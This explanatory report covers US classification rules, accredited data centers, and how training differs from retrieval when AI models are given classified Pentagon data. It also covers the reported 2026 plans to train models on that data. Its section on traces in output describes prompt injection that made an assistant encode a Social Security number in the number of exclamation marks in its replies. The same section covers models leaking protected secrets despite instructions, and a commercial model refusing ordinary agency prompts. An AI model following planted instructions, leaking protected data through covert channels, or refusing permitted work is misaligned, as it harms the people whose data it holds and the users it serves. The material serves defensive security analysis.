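# Training AI Models on Classified Pentagon Data in Accredited Data Centers

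## Classified data, accredited computers and how a model learns

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War) was discussing secure environments where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Models already read classified files on Pentagon networks to answer questions, but they retain nothing from the files afterwards. Training changes the model itself, so the classified data affects the model that everyone uses from then on.

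### Who may see a secret

*Executive Order 13526*, issued by President Barack Obama in 2009, governs classification in the United States. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees it. The order sets three levels based on the harm that disclosure could reasonably cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The official who classifies information must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, weapons systems and intelligence sources.

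In a hypothetical case, a welder in a foreign naval yard has told American intelligence that the sonar on a new class of submarine fails above twelve knots. The resulting report is Top Secret because so few people work on the submarine that the foreign navy could find the welder by asking who knew about the flaw.

A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified data up to a given level. Under the executive order, a person also needs a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that the job requires the particular information. For example, one American analyst with a Top Secret clearance studies a foreign navy's submarines, and another with the same clearance studies air-defense radars on a different continent. The radar analyst has signed the agreement but may not open a report on the submarines' sonar, because the radar work doesn't require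 it.

For a source as exposed as the welder, an agency may want a stricter control than case-by-case judgments about who needs to see the report. It can put the report in a compartment, a set of classified data open only to people it has specifically admitted. The main system of this kind is Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which protects intelligence sources and methods. According to DoD's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, a training text for Pentagon staff, a person needs a Top Secret clearance to enter the SCI program and then a separate indoctrination for each compartment. Special access programs work in a similar way and can cover military operations as well as intelligence. Ordinarily only a few department heads and their principal deputies may create one, and they must keep the circle of people "reasonably small". Even a general with a Top Secret clearance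 has no more right to read the welder's report than the radar analyst does, unless the general has been admitted to its compartment.

All of this relies on labels. The agency that writes a report must label which portions are classified and at what level, and anyone who later extracts or summarizes the report must carry the labels over to the new document. Classification normally lasts 25 years at most, but the limit does not apply to information that would reveal a human source, so the welder's report could stay secret for longer than any computer now holding it will run. In 2026 ISOO reported that an appeals panel had upheld the classification of a Secret telegram from 1963 on human intelligence grounds.

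### Accredited buildings and accredited machines

The room where the naval analyst reads the report and the computer that stores it both need accreditation, the formal approval of a facility or computer system to hold data of a given sensitivity. For compartmented intelligence (SCI), the *Glossary of Security Terms, Definitions, and Acronyms* (2008) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) defines accreditation as certification by the responsible security authority that a place or system has met the director's standards. Under ODNI's directive *ICD 705*, staff may process, store, use or discuss SCI only in an accredited facility, known as a SCIF. A data center can be a SCIF. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reported in July that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and the defense contractor Leidos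 would run CoreWeave's cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers.

The Pentagon has a separate scale for cloud systems, in which customers use a provider's pool of computers. It assigns each system an impact level (IL) that combines the sensitivity of the data with the harm a breach would cause. The *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), defines four levels, which are not numbered consecutively. The table also includes IL7, which the guide does not define.

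| Level | Data it may hold | How users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet |
| IL4 | Unclassified data that agencies must still safeguard | The Pentagon's unclassified network; some outside customers may use the internet |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including that of national security systems | As for IL4 |
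| IL6 | Classified data up to Secret | SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret data, or another approved circuit |
| IL7 | The most highly classified data, by common usage | No published rule in the guide |

The uncertainty about IL7 matters because the invented report is Top Secret and so could not be stored on an IL6 system. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025), a companion volume for the offices that buy cloud services, leaves everything above Secret to other Pentagon policies. Officials still use the IL7 label, which appears beside IL6 in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 announcement of deals with eight technology companies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as "a semi-official term". Outsiders can therefore learn the requirements for an IL6 system from the guides, but not those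 for an IL7 system.

Approval at IL4 and above takes two steps. First, DISA assesses a provider's cloud service and, if it passes, grants a provisional authorization, which covers only that service, not the whole company or the building. Then an official responsible for a particular mission considers the risk to that mission's data and signs an authorization to operate. DISA calls the provisional authorization an "acknowledgement of risk", and the phrase also fits the second step. A responsible official has examined and accepted the remaining risks of an accredited system, but this doesn't guarantee that the system is secure.

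The second signature covers people, procedures and technology together, for one specific mission, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of the approval process from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Other people who want to use the same software for a different mission need a new authorization, although program managers and contractors commonly believe that an existing approval will carry over. By the same reasoning, permission to run a question-answering model on a classified network would probably not extend to training a model on the same machines, but this is an inference from the general rule, not a published Pentagon decision. It is also hard to estimate how long a new approval would take, because Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline figures and found none.

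An IL6 service is cut off from the internet. It must run on infrastructure separate from the rest of the provider's cloud, and users reach it through SIPRNet, so nobody can log in from a home computer or an ordinary office. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes one example, Azure Government Secret, which cleared US citizens operate from three accredited regions more than 500 miles apart, with a direct connection to SIPRNet. The software may be familiar, because DISA expects an IL6 service to be an exact or close copy of what the provider sells commercially.

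Because of this separation, an AI company cannot use the internet to monitor how people use its model or to update it. Someone has to bring in new software and model files through an approved transfer, and anything that leaves needs approval too. Pentagon staff may not move a device from a classified network to an unclassified one, "even if the device's memory has been purged", according to DoD's training text. The rule guards against spillage, which is when information passes from a higher level of classification or protection to a lower one.

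Isolating a network keeps outsiders out, but it doesn't limit what each user inside can read. The naval analyst and the radar analyst may well have accounts on the same Top Secret network, where only the permissions on individual files stop each from reading what the other can.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a very long calculation. Software turns text into numbers, combines them with a much larger set of numbers, called weights, through multiplication, addition and a few other simple operations, and turns the result back into text. A large model has many billions of weights. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, explains that training on numerous examples sets the weights, which determine what output a given input produces.

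Training works by prediction. The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the model the opening of a passage. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then checks how much probability went to the token that really did come next, and computes an error, which engineers call the loss. The usual formula is

L = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the passage begins "The sonar fails above" and the next word is "twelve". A model that has never met the report might give "twelve" a probability of 0.02, for a loss of about 3.9. The software now works out, for every weight w, how the loss would change if that weight moved very slightly, and shifts the weight a little way in the direction that brings the loss down:

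new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small step size that the engineers choose. If repeated steps raise the probability of "twelve" to 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.5. The probabilities are invented, but the arithmetic is standard. In practice, the software averages over many passages before each step.

Engineers who build a model from scratch repeat this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an existing model, with a smaller and more specialized body of text. NTIA gives the example of adding text from a language that the original training material lacked. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than training from scratch, so a military version of a commercial model would ordinarily start from the commercial model's weights.

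Inference is the use of a trained model. Someone types a question, and the software calculates an answer. The software doesn't compare that answer with a correct one and adjust the weights, so the weights stay the same.

### One report, two paths

If the naval analyst pastes the welder's report into a model's input and asks whether it fits with earlier reports about the submarine, the software turns the text into tokens. During the session, the computer holds those tokens and the intermediate results calculated from them in working memory, so the model can quote the report, shorten it or compare it with another. When the session ends and the software clears that memory, the file of weights is exactly the same as it was before the session. If the radar analyst opens a new session an hour later and asks about submarine sonar, the welder's report does not affect the answer.

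That holds for the model, but not necessarily for the systems around it. A chat program may save transcripts, administrators may keep logs, and the search systems that fetch documents for a model have their own stores. But each of those copies is a file, so a security officer can find it, check its markings, and restrict it to the right compartment or destroy it. Handling them gets more complicated if somebody later fine-tunes a model on saved transcripts, because a report that the model had only read then becomes training data.

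Now suppose instead that engineers put the welder's submarine report into a fine-tuning set with fifty thousand others. Every sentence in every report contributes to small shifts in the weights, so the final weights are the joint result of the original training and all the reports. No part of the weights file is the submarine report, and the file contains no title, Top Secret marking or compartment label that an administrator could search for. Deleting the report from the training set afterwards doesn't change the weights.

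Engineers cannot tell from the arithmetic alone how much the model has retained. It may never produce the figure of twelve knots, and may have learned only how such reports are written, for instance how they grade a source's reliability. Or it may give the figure to anyone who asks about the submarine. Engineers can test for this by asking the model questions, but a series of harmless answers does not prove that no question would produce the figure.

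The agency might find a month later that the report should never have been in the training set. DoD's instructions for spillage are to notify the security contact at once, secure the area, and not delete, forward or read further in the suspected file. These instructions are written for a file that someone can identify and isolate, but here the suspected file is the whole model. The only certain remedy is to withdraw the model, return to the weights saved before the fine-tuning, and repeat the fine-tuning without the report. The agency then pays for the computing time twice, and the analysts go without the model in the meantime.

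When the welder's report was only a document, a permission setting let the naval analyst open it and kept the radar analyst out. After training, both analysts query the same model weights. An administrator can block the radar analyst from using the model entirely, but cannot block access to only what the model learned from the report.

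## 2024 to early 2026: models that read classified files but do not learn from them

Commercial language models first reached classified American networks in 2024, through Microsoft and then through a partnership between Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon. In both cases the weights stayed fixed after installation.

### Microsoft's isolated GPT-4

In May 2024 Microsoft switched on a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, on a cloud with no connection to the internet. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that the work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the system. The CIA had launched its own chatbot the year before, but only for unclassified material.

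The copy was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, told Manson that this kept the government's model "clean". He was worried about questions as well as files, saying, "You don't want it to learn on the questions that you're asking". An analyst who asks forty questions in a week about one foreign shipyard reveals an interest in it, even without pasting in a report.

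A company that runs a public chatbot may train its next model on saved conversations. Conversations with Microsoft's system stayed on a network that only the government could reach, so nobody could train on them without deliberately deciding to.

The service went live before the intelligence agencies had tested and accredited it, and formal approval came in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced that its OpenAI service, now with the newer GPT-4o, was authorized for Top Secret work. DISA authorized the service for IL6 a few weeks later. It was then approved for every level of classification, as Microsoft vice president Phillips (2025) pointed out in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*. Microsoft promised that prompts and outputs would stay inside the Top Secret cloud, that OpenAI would have no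 access to them, and that nobody would use them to train other models. These are a vendor's assurances about its own product, although the network's isolation makes the one about OpenAI easy to believe.

### Claude and Claude Gov

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, announced that they would offer Anthropic's Claude language models to intelligence and defense agencies on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic supplied the model, and other companies ran it inside Palantir's software in an IL6 environment, where it could take data classified up to Secret. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) notes that Claude's deployment on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System was separate from the agreement Anthropic signed directly with the Pentagon in July 2025.

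Accounts differ on which company first deployed its models on classified networks and whether it was the only one. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that his was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. GPT-4 was on those networks earlier, but Microsoft had installed it, not OpenAI. In February 2026 Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* described Claude as the only model available in the military's classified systems. That is hard to reconcile with Phillips, who ten months earlier had named Palantir as an early adopter of the OpenAI service on Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Perhaps few military offices had begun using the service, since each mission needs its own authorization to operate, but the public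 record doesn't settle the question.

How much Anthropic could see or change on these networks became a legal question in 2026, when the company sued over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on unrebutted evidence from Anthropic that deployed models are static and that the company cannot access, alter or shut them down, or view the Pentagon's prompts. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model instead of patching the existing one, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers test the new model before it replaces the old one. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with baselines and human answers. Six months before the ruling, unnamed sources had given Axios opposite accounts of whether Anthropic could see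 how the military used its model.

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, since March 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), published that June, lists four improvements: the models refuse less often when given classified information, understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more proficient in languages important to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An intelligence office would probably run into such refusals more often, because many of its documents carry markings that a commercial model may treat as a reason to stop.

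### How retrieval puts a file in front of the model

A model with fixed weights contains nothing from last night's reports, so other software has to supply them when someone asks a question. The usual method is retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents in a separate store and adds them to the model's input. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) explains retrieval with an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company, Unstructured, prepares files for such systems. Raymond imagines an analyst working on Iraq who needs reports from her own region but has "no business reading reports from covert assets on Chinese military technology".

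Long before she asks anything, software converts the agency's files into clean text. Some are in unusual classified formats, and others may be scans or tables. The software then cuts the text into passages, typically of a few hundred words. A small additional model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The vectors go into an index, and each one points back to its passage.

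The analyst now asks for the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf. The software turns her question into a vector too and compares it with those in the index. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the vector for the question, d is the vector for a passage, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. The software calculates q · d by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (0.8, 0.6) and a passage on naval deployments is (0.6, 0.8), both have length 1, so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage on parking permits, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The deployment passage can rank high even if it mentions destroyers but never uses the word "warship", whereas a plain keyword search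 for "warship" would miss it.

The system must also retrieve only what the analyst is permitted to see. In German's account, the analyst's assistant searches a library that holds only documents related to her work, so a question about spies in China returns nothing. Other systems keep one large index, label each passage with its document's markings, and search only the passages that the user's clearance and compartments allow. Filtering before ranking is safer than filtering afterward. If the software picked the ten best passages and then removed four, the analyst could infer from the gap that restricted reports on her subject exist.

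The software then adds the permitted passages to the model's input, along with the question and usually an instruction to answer from them. The model runs on a secure server and generates a reply. When the session ends, the classified reports stay in the library, but the system erases the questions and answers, which German says is a common setting in secure installations.

An agency can enforce permissions document by document here because each report stays a separate file until it is used. If an administrator withdraws the analyst's access to the report, her next search no longer returns it. If the agency discovers that a source lied, staff can delete that one report and its index entries, and no later answer will draw on it. The two analysts in the submarine example could share one model, because only the naval analyst's search would return the welder's report.

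The filter depends on accurate labels, though. If the conversion software drops a marking when it splits a file, the index will treat a Top Secret paragraph as if it had a lower classification. Someone also has to update people's permissions when they change jobs.

By early 2026 a small industry sold such systems to the government. One platform, Ask Sage, had subscriptions from 14,000 teams in 27 agencies and did about 65 percent of its business with the Pentagon. German doesn't report how many of those teams worked with classified data. The Pentagon's own chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, had drawn more than a million users since its launch in December 2025, but it was only for unclassified work and could not search outside databases of classified files.

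### What reading cannot supply

Retrieval works well for facts that someone has written down, but much expert skill has never been put in writing. An imagery analyst who has studied ten thousand satellite photographs may recognize a decoy missile launcher from its shadow or how snow melts on it. The analyst might struggle to explain that judgment, so the library has no record of it to retrieve. Staff can put a few labeled photographs in the input, and models do pick up patterns from examples, but only so many photographs fit, and the benefit ends with the session. Fine-tuning on all ten thousand would shift the model's weights toward the analyst's judgments, and every later user would benefit. This follows from how the two methods work, but the size of the gain on real classified imagery is not public.

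The other limit is the size of the input. Fifty thousand reports of 600 words each come to 30 million words, or roughly 40 million tokens. A model with a million-token input can read one fortieth of that at a time. This hardly affects the warship count, because a few passages contain the answer. It is a much bigger problem if the analyst asks whether a foreign navy's ship maintenance has changed over ten years. The evidence may consist of small differences across thousands of reports, none of which looks much like the question, so the similarity search is unlikely to pick them.

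Engineers can partly get around this by having the model read the archive in batches, take notes on each, and work from the notes. But the notes leave out details that seemed unimportant at the time, and the model must read everything again when a later question needs them. Training doesn't give perfect recall either. A fine-tuned model may blur two reports together or invent one, and it cannot reliably point to the document behind a claim. Retrieval remains the better tool for exact figures and traceable sources, even where a trained model is available.

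Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the agencies' dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." If they feed a model too little, "it can't do its job".

### Traces of the input in the output

A permission filter controls what enters the model's input, but not who later reads the answer. Suppose the Iraq analyst has three compartmented reports in her session and asks the model to draft a memo for an allied government without revealing anything in them. A security reviewer would check the memo for names, places and figures from the reports. Two studies from 2026 suggest a text could pass this check and still contain traces of what the model had read.

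Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked it for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Over 420 trials per model, the second copy was right 79 percent of the time for Llama 4, 78 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The secret word never appeared in any story, but when it was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

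Stricter instructions changed the trace but did not remove it. When the researchers told the models to avoid every theme associated with the word, most of them wrote conspicuously about something else. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at more than ninety. The guesser now tended to choose the wrong story. For GPT-5.4 it was right only 9 percent of the time, and a reader who knows about this tendency can reverse the guess. The stricter instruction made it much harder to name the exact word without a list to choose from. Across seven models, guessers named it in 45 of 210 attempts under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stricter one.

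Leakage depended heavily on the kind of writing. Short jokes leaked nothing, mainly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 leaked clearly. An intelligence memo is more like an essay than a story, so the 79 percent figure probably overstates the danger for routine reports. But leakage rose for every model when the secret word was in the user's message instead of the standing instructions, reaching 94 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. Many retrieval systems put their passages in the user's message, next to the question.

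Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tried to recover exact numbers from the inputs of eight commercial models. They gave each model a random number with an instruction to protect it, and all eight refused to reveal it when asked directly. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of numbers of the same length. They trained a small separate model, called a decoder, on answers produced with secret numbers they had chosen. The decoder learned to infer unknown secret numbers from new answers.

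| Length of secret | Best result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | Whole number right in 100% of cases (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1% |
| 4 digits | Whole number right in 82% of cases (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits right (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 10% |

Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, never exceeded chance at four digits or more.

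The researchers' explanation is that a protected number goes missing. If a model has an instruction to protect 47 and someone asks it for random two-digit numbers, 47 turns up less than once in a hundred, and the decoder detects the gap. They measured this for a secret of N digits as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

where P(secret) is how often the secret appears among the N-digit numbers that the model produces. The result is 0 if the secret appears as often as chance predicts and 1 if it never appears. Across the eight models, more suppression went with more leakage (a rank correlation of 0.95), although this mostly reflects the gap between the models that leaked and the two that resisted. Longer warnings could backfire. On Claude Opus 4.6 the decoder got 5 percent of digits right when the instruction was a terse line and 64 percent when it was a wordy confidentiality policy. Other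 numbers in the same input, which no instruction protected, stayed at chance.

This is a reason for classified systems to use filters rather than instructions. A retrieved report does not normally come with an order to protect a particular figure, so the number decoder would have little to detect. It would have more to detect if an agency let the model read a compartmented figure and relied on a warning to keep it out of the answers. With a per-document filter, the model never receives the figure when it answers a user who is not authorized to see it.

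Ordinary prose can also leak information, though less precisely. Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether a decoder could tell from Claude Opus 4.6's routine writing that its input had included a specific personal fact, such as a health condition. They scored each method by its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms. The decoder scored 0.32, compared with 0.06 for a model that looked for a mention of the fact. The test covered one fictional person's profile. In intelligence work, a foreign official might similarly read a bland memo and infer that the Americans have a report on some subject, without learning what the report says.

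An attacker who can get text into the input has a stronger method, prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. The researchers used it to make an AI assistant encode a nine-digit Social Security number in the number of exclamation marks in its replies. With Claude Opus 4.6, they obtained the first digit in 68 of 70 trials and the other eight in 52 of those 68. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they obtained the first digit in 62 of 70 trials and the other eight in 29 of those 62. Intelligence archives contain text written by adversaries, such as captured documents and intercepted messages, so retrieval could bring planted instructions into a session. The adversary would still need a way to see the output.

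Neither study tested a classified system. An attacker needs to query the model, or a similar one, to train a decoder, and then needs to obtain answers that the model produced with the secret in its input. An outsider would find both difficult on an isolated network, but an employee with an account can already query the model and may receive such answers in colleagues' drafts as part of the job.

### Logs, caches and the index

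The software around the model creates simpler risks. With an ordinary commercial chatbot, German notes, a document may end up in a temporary cache that the provider can see. A government installation removes the outside provider but still produces records. Claude Gov, for example, runs with a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot read the scores and that the monitor cannot block or change anything. Even so, a high score attached to an analyst's name and a date is information about classified work and needs protection.

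Erasing every session also makes it harder to catch spies. An investigator who suspects an employee of collecting reports for a foreign government needs to know what the employee asked and what the system returned. But keeping those logs creates a new archive that mixes material from many compartments, and few people will have permission to read all of it. Agencies have not made public how they have resolved this.

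A cache can leak restricted information even when the filter works perfectly. To save computing time, some systems store an answer and reuse it when another person asks a similar question. If the software doesn't check permissions again, a colleague without access to the Iraq analyst's reports could receive an answer based on them. Engineers can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each set of permissions, though the system can then reuse fewer answers. An agency should also guard the index as strictly as the files, because Fairoze and colleagues cite earlier research in which vectors like those in the index revealed sensitive attributes of the sentences behind them.

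### What Claude Gov had already learned

Fine-tuning models for classified work predates March 2026. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed that month, mentions "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". According to the complaint, Anthropic built Claude Gov on direct feedback from national security agencies. None of the four improvements Anthropic advertised requires training on real classified information. For instance, engineers could reduce refusals with mock reports that carry invented Secret markings, and improve the model's ability in a language with text that anyone can buy.

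Anthropic has not published the training data, so there is only indirect evidence that it contained no classified files. The March 2026 report in MIT Technology Review described learning from classified data as a new development. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that until then "models were only allowed to read classified data, not learn from it."

That summary fits what is public about the leading companies' models, but it is too broad for AI in general. The Top Secret authorizations Microsoft announced in January 2025 included Azure Machine Learning, a service agencies could use to train open-source models or build their own. Microsoft also left customers the choice of fine-tuning OpenAI's models on their own data. Agencies therefore had authorized tools for training on Top Secret data fourteen months before the Pentagon's discussions became public. It is not known whether any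 agency used them to train a language model on classified text. The discussions reported in March 2026 went further, because the AI companies themselves would do the training.

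## March 2026: the reported plan to train on classified data

James O'Donnell reported the discussions in MIT Technology Review on March 17, 2026. His main source was a US defense official who spoke on background, meaning he could use the information but not name the official. Two other people, also unnamed, described where the training would happen. The Pentagon had not commented on the plans when the article was published.

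### Who said what

| What O'Donnell reported | His source |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon is discussing secure environments where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data | No source in the sentence itself; the headline credits the defense official |
| Training should make the models more accurate and effective in certain tasks | The defense official |
| The Pentagon would still own the data | The defense official |
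| Company staff with clearance might see the data in rare cases | The defense official |
| The Pentagon would first evaluate models trained on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite imagery | The defense official |
| Training would take place in an accredited data center that pairs a copy of a model with classified data | Two people familiar with how such operations work |

The two people who described the data center knew how such operations generally work, but may have known nothing about this plan. Their account is believable mainly because classified data has to stay in an accredited facility, so anyone who wants to train a model on it must bring the model to the data.

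beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, a blog post, reproduces O'Donnell's opening paragraphs, and they are more cautious than some of the coverage that followed. He wrote that the Pentagon "is discussing plans", though his own headline shortened this to "is planning". In Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the Pentagon "is making plans". O'Donnell's wording leaves open the possibility that nobody with the authority to approve the idea had done so. Engadget also wrote that the Pentagon would train the copies, whereas in O'Donnell's account the AI companies would do it.

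News outlets reported the rule on access less accurately. According to the official, company staff "might in rare cases access the data if they have appropriate security clearance". The key points at the top of The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* mention the clearance but omit the rare cases, which appear only further down the page. Engadget wrote that someone from a company could in rare cases be granted a clearance, which wrongly suggests that the clearance is rare rather than the access. If a company had 200 cleared engineers, most of them would never see a classified report from the training set on the official's account, but a reader of The Decoder's key points could easily conclude that all 200 would.

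OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* had already promised that cleared OpenAI engineers would help the government use its models on classified networks. Engineers can help run a model without reading the classified material behind it, so the agreement is little help in estimating how rarely company staff would read such material under the reported plan.

### The case for training

The official expected better accuracy "in certain tasks". These probably include intelligence work that depends on historical context. For example, if a foreign army moves forty fuel trucks to a railhead in September, newspapers and commercial data may not show whether this is a routine exercise or preparation for an attack, but classified reports on the previous ten Septembers might. A model trained on those reports could learn what a normal September looks like and flag the difference, even if the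 analyst asks only a general question about the region. Engadget similarly wrote that such a model could give better answers about situations resembling past events that never became public.

Models might also be trained to recognize what appears in images. Data Center Knowledge describes a worker named Wright who traces hundreds of outlines a day on satellite images, including one of a Tupolev Tu-160 bomber parked on a Russian base. A training program compares the model's guesses with these outlines, which serve as the correct answers. The same method can also train models to recognize activity. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery from satellites and aircraft, told Defense One (2025) that the agency would have models for equipment "or even behaviors that we want to prioritize".

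German describes a more ordinary benefit for private companies, where an assistant trained on a firm's own files could use the firm's language fluently and find connections across its records. The same reasoning applies to military reports because they are full of abbreviations and fixed formats that rarely appear on the public internet.

All this makes a gain plausible, but the official told O'Donnell only that one was expected, without giving a measurement. A trained model will probably outperform the same model with no access to classified files, but analysts already have models that can retrieve those files. The case for training therefore depends on how much it adds to a good retrieval system, and nobody has published a figure for that. The Pentagon would also have to weigh any gain against a security risk. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told O'Donnell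 that a model shared across the department could give people information they aren't cleared to see.

### Hegseth's demand for speed

Much of the urgency came from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, he directed the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He told senior officials that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model's behavior doesn't fully match what people intend.

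Hegseth listed two decades of operational data among America's main advantages, and most of the strategy's practical effect comes from his orders on cataloging and sharing data. Every part of the Pentagon had 30 days to deliver a catalog of its data at all classification levels. The Chief Digital and AI Office may order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law firm's blog, gives developers and operators as examples of such users. An office that refuses a request from the Chief Digital and AI Office has seven days to justify the refusal to the Pentagon's research chief. Similar rules are to apply to intelligence data.

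Three days later Hegseth explained his reasoning in a speech in Texas, which the Department of War published as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He said that too much data was "stranded" in databases invisible to "operators, engineers and industry", and that officials who obstructed access could lose their jobs. His mention of industry is the closest he came in public to the idea that O'Donnell reported two months later.

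The strategy's public text never mentions training models on classified data, and it falls well short of ordering it. Hegseth wants to open the data for "AI exploitation", a phrase that covers search and retrieval as well as training. He also refers to special initiatives in a classified annex, which may include training. The strategy clearly helps anyone who wants to assemble a training set, because offices now need a reason to withhold useful files. It also commits the Pentagon to work with other agencies on technical standards for new secure data centers, which training on classified data would need.

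Hegseth has demanded that the newest commercial models be in military use within 30 days of their public release, which is hard to combine with training on classified data. That training changes only one model's weights, so engineers would have to repeat the training and testing whenever the company released a better model. If that took three months, analysts would have to choose in the meantime between the newest model without the classified training and an older one with it.

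### Computer vision came first

The Pentagon has paid companies to help train AI on military imagery since long before chatbots. In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Drones were recording more video over Iraq and Syria than analysts could watch. Work told the team to organize a data-labeling effort and obtain computer vision software, which identifies objects in pictures, for use against the Islamic State. An early Department of War account described a backlog of millions of hours of video and an initial list of 38 classes of objects for the software to identify.

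NGA took charge of Maven's imagery work in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2024 it invited bids for Sequoia, a data-labeling contract worth up to $708 million and lasting up to seven years, and posted the full request on a classified website (NGA, 2024). Enabled Intelligence, the Virginia startup that employs Wright, won the contract in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). NGA officials called Sequoia the government's largest AI data-labeling project to date, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*.

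Some of the data that Enabled Intelligence labels is classified. In an announcement by Melwood, an organization that was helping the company recruit neurodivergent analysts, chief executive Peter Kant credited Enabled Intelligence's success to its ability to "annotate classified data sets." Contractors had therefore handled classified training data before March 2026, so The Decoder's statement that earlier contracts covered only older computer vision models and "commercially available data" is too narrow. The new element in O'Donnell's report was that makers of large language models might also train on such data.

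The Maven precedent shows that the government can clear a contractor's staff, give them secret images and get useful software in return. It is less helpful for judging the safety of the new plan, because Maven's early software could only mark a place in a video frame and assign it one of 38 labels. It could not reveal, for example, which spy had reported that a vehicle would be there. A language model answers questions in free text, and its training data might include the spy's report as well as the image, so its answers could expose the source.

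### An unclassified first stage

The official said the Pentagon intended to evaluate models trained on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite imagery, before it allowed any training on classified data. One possible source is NGA's Unclassified Data Lake, which has 1.4 million licensed images from sources including the satellite companies Planet and ICEYE. Engineers from government, industry and universities can already train models on it. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon would use this collection for the evaluation.

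In a sensible test, engineers would keep some images labeled by analysts out of the training set and count how many the model identifies correctly before and after training. They could also learn how many labeled images the model needs and whether training has made it worse at other work, such as summarizing text. They would run one of Maven's detectors on the same images too, because a smaller program would be cheaper than a large language model if it found aircraft as well.

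The results are less certain to apply to classified data. Enabled Intelligence's staff label radar images, video, foreign-language audio and hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light. A model whose performance improves on ordinary photographs may improve less on these. A test on satellite images would be even less informative about written intelligence, where the difficulty may be deciding whether a source is lying.

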